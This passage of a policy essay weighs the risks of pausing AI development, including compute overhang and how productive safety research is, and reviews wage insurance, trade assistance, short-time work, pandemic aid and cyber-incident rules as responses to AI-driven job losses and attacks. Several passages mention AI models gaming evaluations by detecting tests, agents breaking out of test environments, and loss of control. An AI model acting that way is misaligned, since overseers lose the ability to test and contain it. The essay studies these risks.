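A pause might only store up progress for later. Factories keep making chips while companies wait, and researchers keep having ideas. When the pause ends, a company could use the accumulated chips and ideas all at once and move through the dangerous stage faster than it would have without a pause. People in the field call this stored potential an overhang.

In Gan's scenario, a company that pauses for 12 months at the start and then returns to its usual habits reaches the final milestone only 5.2 months late. It makes up more than half of the delay because it has four times as much compute as it would have had at the same stage without the pause.

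Ideas can also accumulate during a pause. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that if advanced AI is close, pausing work on software efficiency can greatly increase the maximum speed of a later takeoff. As soon as work resumes, a company with plenty of hardware can put more AI researchers to work on the unused improvements. Carlsmith worries that a sudden release of stored progress could harm a society that has had no chance to adapt to it. On that view, a badly planned pause would add to social disruption even if nobody lost control of AI.

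Faster development after a pause might reduce risk, even if safety research achieves nothing. Under that assumption, Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points. This is because the company waits with a fairly harmless model, which adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, and then spends less time with dangerous models, which cuts it by 0.20. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk instead.

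This depends on the assumption that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed. Like Gan, I'm wary of this, because a company that passes several milestones in a month has less time to test each model and notice problems.

The better reply is that a law can end gradually. A company that learns first and then repeats the normal path can't use its extra compute for a sprint, because the rule keeps capability research at 12.5% after the pause. Carlsmith also warns against picturing a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He would continue the restraint as a series of checks, with a new decision at each level of capability. The objection is strongest against a pause with a fixed end and nothing to follow it, or against an agreement that collapses.

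A longer pause also lets companies accumulate more compute before training resumes. The AI Futures Project calls idle compute "dry tinder" and thinks it is less of a problem for a domestic slowdown, which could last only about a year. If compute quadruples every year, companies would have four times as much after a one-year pause and about a thousand times as much after a five-year pause. The second figure is too high in practice, since few companies would keep buying chips at that rate if they couldn't train new models on them. But using chips to serve customers during the pause doesn't remove the overhang, because companies can switch the same chips back to training the day the rule ends.

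### How productive safety research has been

Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. That is a good reason to think research is more productive than it was in 2023, but we can't use it to estimate how much risk a month of research removes.

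The available measurements don't show how much extra time would improve safety. In an Anthropic project on an unsolved safety problem, AI models made far more progress than two human researchers did, which suggests that automation could greatly speed up some safety work. But the result doesn't show that solving the problem would make a takeover less likely. Good scores on automated audits don't establish that either, since a model may score well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

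There is some reason to expect the first months of a delay to be the most useful. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its containment and built a halting system within months. Fixes like these are easy compared with working out how to align a superintelligence, but there are a limited number of them.

Bostrom builds this pattern into his model. He expects moderate safety progress until the critical system exists, then a "safety windfall" lasting weeks or months once researchers can study the system itself. About a year of slower but still fast progress follows, with diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. He often favors building the system quickly and then waiting before deploying it, which is nearly the opposite of Gan's advice to learn first. The phases are Bostrom's guesses, and his plan assumes that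 people can safely keep such a system in a laboratory while they study it, which is a large assumption after July 2026.

Bostrom also finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour launching sooner. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, a long wait adds little safety while people keep dying of things that superintelligence might cure. He counts only the interests of people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations would usually wait longer.

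Carlsmith estimates how much safety progress would justify delaying superintelligence. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if a safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, delay is worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks that is quite easy to achieve for at least a few years.

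In the AI Futures Project's example, regulation lowers the risk by 35 points, so safety research could be far less productive than that and still pass Carlsmith's test. But his calculation describes an idealised slowdown with few side effects. It leaves out the state hazard of AI models already in use, which in Gan's model can make a late or badly designed delay harmful.

Progress in safety can also encourage people to take more risk. Binder's model suggests that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole would, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. A company that halves the risk of its next model might then release it a year earlier.

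Better measurement would itself reduce the services customers lose to regulation. In Gan's scenario, a government that can rule out only productivity below 69% of the assumed level has to impose a policy that deprives customers of 13% of services over five years. If it could rule out anything below the assumed level, the loss would fall to 4.1%. Embedded evaluators could start collecting the evidence now by recording how often agents of similar capability break out of their test environments before and after a company adopts a new safety method, and whether the method still works on the next model. Several years of such records would give a rough idea of how fast researchers learn and how much of that knowledge lasts. The records would be less informative about a permanent loss of control, because researchers would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened from smaller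 failures.

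## Whether public programmes and preparation reduce disruption

Mass layoffs and cyberattacks have happened many times, so there is evidence about which public programmes help people through them. Most of it comes from shocks that were smaller or shorter than the one many people expect from AI. Nobody can test how well a law prevents a permanent loss of control over AI, because such a loss has never happened.

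### What AI has done to jobs so far

Call centres are a likely place for early job losses because chatbots can do much of the same work. Worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, half of the call centre workers who move on take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move into better-paid work such as technical support or software.

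By contrast, Philippine contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to the national industry association. The economist JC Punongbayan cites these figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The association has cut its best-case target for the wider outsourcing industry in 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million, but even the lower target requires growth of about 4% a year. In Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, argues that AI is fuelling the industry's expansion.

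Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippines can gain work from richer countries while the worldwide total falls, and the Philippine association's figures also include back-office staff. The worldwide decline is slow enough that a call centre company can shrink at the same rate without laying anyone off, because many workers leave each year through ordinary turnover.

The best 2026 study of AI and employment overall is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (revised 2026), which uses payroll records for millions of American workers up to June. They found no sign of widespread job loss. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Companies were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

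Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026. That doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who can't find programming work and takes a job in a shop counts as employed.

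If AI is causing the fall in hiring, the usual programmes are a poor fit because they help people who have lost a job. Unemployment benefits generally require a work record, and wage insurance requires an old wage to compare with the new one, so a graduate whom nobody hires gets neither. Punongbayan suggests paid apprenticeships to replace the simple tasks on which recruits used to learn. These are aimed more directly at the people who seem to be affected first.

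### Cyberattacks and the PHP fixes

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind. It also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

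A month earlier, defenders had faced a more alarming case involving PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites while they waited for the fix or installed it. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

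The first five days therefore went much better than many people had feared. Rapid fixes and temporary restrictions probably helped, but we can't tell how much from one case. AI had also helped defenders by finding the flaws.

### Wage insurance

Anthropic and Amodei both propose wage insurance, which has better evidence behind it than most help for displaced workers. The US government has offered it to workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. From 2009, if a worker's new job paid no more than $50,000 a year, the scheme generally paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000.

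Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after reaching the age limit of 50. The two groups should be almost identical except for their eligibility for wage insurance. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which might distort the comparison. The researchers corrected for this by making the same comparison among workers whose applications for trade assistance the government had refused.

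The data cover 76,500 workers. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, which was about a quarter more than the $68,630 average for workers just too young to qualify. The scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

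Most of the gain came from people returning to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that wage insurance also encouraged people to move into growing industries, as supporters had hoped. An earlier study of workers in Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), suggests that wage insurance, which doesn't require a course, may have similar long-run effects to retraining.

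Wage insurance took a long time to become useful. Economists were proposing it by 1984, but Congress did not introduce a pilot until 2002. The pilot required workers to find a new job within 26 weeks, and few claimed the money. Congress dropped the deadline in 2009. More than 40% of the eligible workers in the study who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so the original rule would have excluded them.

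The results may not hold in a much larger programme. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new claims for unemployment benefits were eligible, and employers didn't know which applicants were eligible. If millions of people had the same subsidy, they would compete for the same vacancies, and employers might offer lower wages because the government would make up part of the difference. The subsidy also doesn't help people whom no employer wants to hire at any reasonable wage.

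### Trade adjustment assistance

That wage insurance scheme was a small part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 to give income support and retraining to workers who lost their jobs to imports. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that workers at first had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Officials interpreted this test so strictly that they rejected all of the first 26 applications. The first approvals came in November 1969, seven years after the law passed.

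Congress loosened the test in 1974 and told officials to decide within 60 days. Officials approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. But the Reagan administration took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. The programme never recovered that reach. Competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. The programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, so it would have needed 15 years to help 2 million. Workers who got help often waited months or years for it.

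Estimates of the training's value conflict. In 2012 the research company Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, mainly because people earned less while they trained. But it followed participants for only four years, during a deep recession. A 2018 study by Benjamin Hyman, who later co-wrote the wage insurance study, made a fairer comparison by using differences in how often government investigators approve applications, since workers are assigned to investigators almost at random. Hyman found that workers gave up roughly $10,000 in income during training and then earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the gains faded in states that offered only short courses. His estimate deserves more weight than Mathematica's because it deals better with differences between people who enter the programme and people who don't.

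The programme may also have reduced political anger. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 US election, job losses to foreign competition reduced the governing party's vote more than other job losses did. The effect was larger where officials had refused a greater share of applicants. Promising help and then withholding it might do more political damage than one would infer from Leibenluft's coverage figures alone.

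Eligibility would be even harder to prove under a similar programme for AI. An official would have to decide whether an insurer cut its claims department because of AI, weak demand or high interest rates. Leibenluft would avoid most of these disputes by improving support for all displaced workers, whatever the cause, and by presuming that people in high-risk occupations qualify for any extra help.

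Retraining also takes time. At its most generous, the trade programme supported people through two and a half years of training. In that time, AI agents could improve enough to do much of the work that a student had sensibly chosen to train for. Shorter courses that trainers design with local employers for hard-to-fill jobs have a better record and leave less time for AI to advance, but they still depend on employers having vacancies.

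### German short-time work

Germany tries to prevent layoffs through short-time work. When an employer has too little work, it can cut employees' hours, and the state normally replaces 60% of the take-home pay they lose, or 67% if they have children. The employer usually pays this money along with wages and claims it back, so workers don't have to wait for an official to approve them individually. In 2009 German output fell by more than 5% and about 1.5 million people were on short-time work at the peak, but unemployment barely rose. In April 2020 almost 6 million people were on short-time work.

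Other things also helped Germany in 2009, so we can't tell from these totals how many jobs the scheme saved. *Does Short-Time Work Save Jobs?* (Balleer, Gehrke and colleagues, 2016) separated the effects of the permanent rules from those of the emergency changes governments make during a recession. The permanent rules saved jobs at a reasonable cost, while the emergency changes appeared to have no effect. One likely reason is that employers can plan around rules they already know.

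Short-time work suits a temporary interruption, such as a cyberattack that closes a factory for a month. Like a retention credit, it is a poor fit for work that AI has permanently taken over. In *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions*, Giupponi and Landais (2023) found that Italy's version kept many people employed, but in a lasting downturn it also held workers in unproductive companies and slowed their move to better ones.

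### Pandemic income support

The American response to COVID-19 is the best test of very large-scale public aid. Unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, and the first relief payments arrived within about three weeks of the president signing the relief law. Congress also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. It chose a flat sum largely because many states' computers could not easily calculate a percentage of each person's lost pay. As a result, about three-quarters of eligible workers could get more in benefits than they had earned.

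The money substantially reduced poverty. The Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure, which counts taxes and benefits, fell from nearly 12% in 2019 to about 9% in 2020 and 7.8% in 2021. It rose to 12.4% in 2022, after most of the support had ended. Paying the money out so quickly also allowed heavy fraud, which federal auditors later found.

Paying employers to keep their staff worked less well. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, the government lent money to small businesses and forgave the loans of those that met conditions such as keeping up their payrolls. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that preserving one job for a year cost $169,000 to $258,000. At most about a third of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to business owners, shareholders and suppliers. Tax credits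 for companies that retrain workers could waste money in the same way, unless officials can tell which jobs are at risk.

Pandemic relief shows that a rich country can send cash to most of its people within weeks, but not that it could do so permanently. The government borrowed the money and expected most of the jobs to return, which they did.

### The reporting law that has not taken effect

Security programmes can also be late. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022, after attacks involving the software company SolarWinds and the fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline. The Act requires organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, but only once the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has completed a detailed rule.

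CISA proposed the incident reporting rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported a new target of September, partly because a government shutdown had disrupted the schedule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. More than four and a half years after Congress acted, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and the rule was not in force when AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn.

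Many organisations that commented on the rule wanted it to cover fewer incidents, cost less and match other reporting rules more closely. A law on AI incidents would attract similar requests. Congress could limit the delay by writing into the statute a simple definition of an incident that applies automatically if the agency misses its deadline.

Companies can still report voluntarily. In November, CISA introduced a more detailed form to help it recognise when separate incidents belong to one campaign. Voluntary sharing depends partly on legal protection, which can lapse. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators want Congress to renew the main American programme for another ten years.

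The 2022 law hasn't taken effect, so nobody can measure its benefits, but older reporting laws offer a rough guide. American states passed laws at different times requiring companies to tell customers when someone had stolen their data. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared the states and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from such breaches by about 6%, a modest benefit. Reports that reach officials within three days could prevent more harm, but only if somebody reads them and passes on the warning.

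### Patching and emergency exercises

A software fix protects only the organisations that install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a security flaw, and England's health service told hospitals to install it. In May, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, exploited the flaw. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found in *Investigation: WannaCry Cyber Attack and the NHS* (2017) that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It estimated that the attack had led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

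The health department had a plan for such an attack but had never tested it locally, so it wasn't immediately clear who should lead. A rehearsal would probably have exposed that problem. But most evidence for emergency exercises comes from reviews like this one, written after something has gone wrong. Researchers can rarely compare hospitals that practised with similar ones that didn't.

An exercise also achieves little if nobody acts on the results. In 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for one. When COVID-19 arrived just over three years later, the government had not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations.

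AI shortens the time organisations have to install a fix. Hospitals had two months to install the fix before WannaCry, but attackers exploited the PHP flaws within five days of the fixes. Annual reminders and voluntary guidance are too slow when organisations have only days. Automatic updates and staff who can install urgent fixes at weekends would help more, though a hospital can't restart a machine that is keeping a patient alive whenever an update arrives.

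### Slowing adoption or preparing for it

A government could also protect workers by slowing the adoption of AI, for example by taxing automation or requiring companies to give long notice before replacing staff. There is less need for this if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, organisations adopt AI slowly anyway. Otherwise, the choice between slowing adoption and preparing for it depends on what each costs.

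Suppose AI will eliminate 120,000 jobs in an industry at a steady rate over one year, and other employers can hire 5,000 of the displaced workers a month. By the end of the year, 60,000 people will be out of work, and the last of them will find jobs a year later. Suppose also that AI will save the industry and its customers $1 billion a month once every company has adopted it.

A law that spread adoption evenly over two years would prevent this queue, because people would lose jobs no faster than other employers could hire them. But it would give up $6 billion of savings. A public programme that doubled hiring to 10,000 a month would also prevent the queue, without delaying adoption. It would be the better choice if it cost less than $6 billion, or $50,000 per displaced worker. Trade Adjustment Assistance spent about $27,000 per worker between 2009 and 2022, based on totals from Hyman and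 colleagues, but nothing in its record suggests that it could double the rate at which a whole industry's former workers find jobs. No programme of this kind could do that if employers elsewhere had no vacancies, and slowing adoption would then be more attractive.

Even slow adoption can leave some people badly off. The American telephone company AT&T took several decades to replace its operators with mechanical switches, but it did so one city at a time, so the change was sudden for the people in each telephone exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that later generations of young women in those cities were as likely to have jobs as before, because clerical and service work grew. But women who were operators when the switches arrived were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later. A law that slows adoption would still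 need to be combined with help for individuals.

Delaying AI also keeps it from people it could help. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which an AI assistant helped customer support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. Organisations also discover many of AI's faults only by using it, as hospitals did with the tool that missed most cases of sepsis. But a small trial can reveal such faults before a whole hospital adopts a tool, so slowing full adoption doesn't have to stop organisations from learning about them.

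Slowing adoption would probably do harm in cybersecurity, because criminals would ignore any restrictions while the people who audit and repair software would have to work without their best tools. The case for delay is stronger where an organisation can't easily reverse its decision, such as when a hospital wants to dismiss all its schedulers. A country that slows adoption alone may lose work to countries that don't, although call centre jobs have been moving abroad for decades without AI.

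### Moderate and severe disruption

Moderate disruption would mean that AI displaces several million workers over a few years while other employers keep hiring, and that cyberattacks become more frequent but still mostly use familiar methods. Existing programmes could then reduce the harm considerably. The evidence is strongest for wage insurance for older workers and for quick cash payments to people who lose their income. Short courses tied to real vacancies are also promising. Ordinary good security practice would prevent much of the harm from cyberattacks, and governments could pay for it where hospitals and small public bodies can't afford it. All of these measures would work better if governments set them up before the layoffs or attacks began. The main gap is help for young people who can't get a first job, since none of the evaluations above is about them.

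Severe disruption is a different problem, partly because of its size. If AI put an additional 10% of the American labour force out of work, about 17 million people would need help. In its busiest year since 1980, Trade Adjustment Assistance approved about 280,000 workers, about a sixtieth as many. Pandemic relief reached enough people but was temporary. Most US government revenue comes from taxes on earnings, so a lasting fall in employment would reduce revenue just as more people needed support. Taxes on AI companies might fill the gap, but no country has tried to fund a large part of its welfare state that way.

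Nobody knows how well wage insurance or retraining would work if most employers were cutting jobs at once, because both depend on workers finding jobs elsewhere. The PHP case leaves a similar question about security. It involved two flaws in one well-known piece of software, and engineers around the world could set aside other work to deal with them. If AI exposed critical flaws in twenty widely used programs in the same week, the same engineers and hospital technicians would have to deal with all of them. Job losses and cyberattacks could also happen at the same time, and an attack that shut down a state's unemployment office during mass layoffs would stop payments that people relied on.
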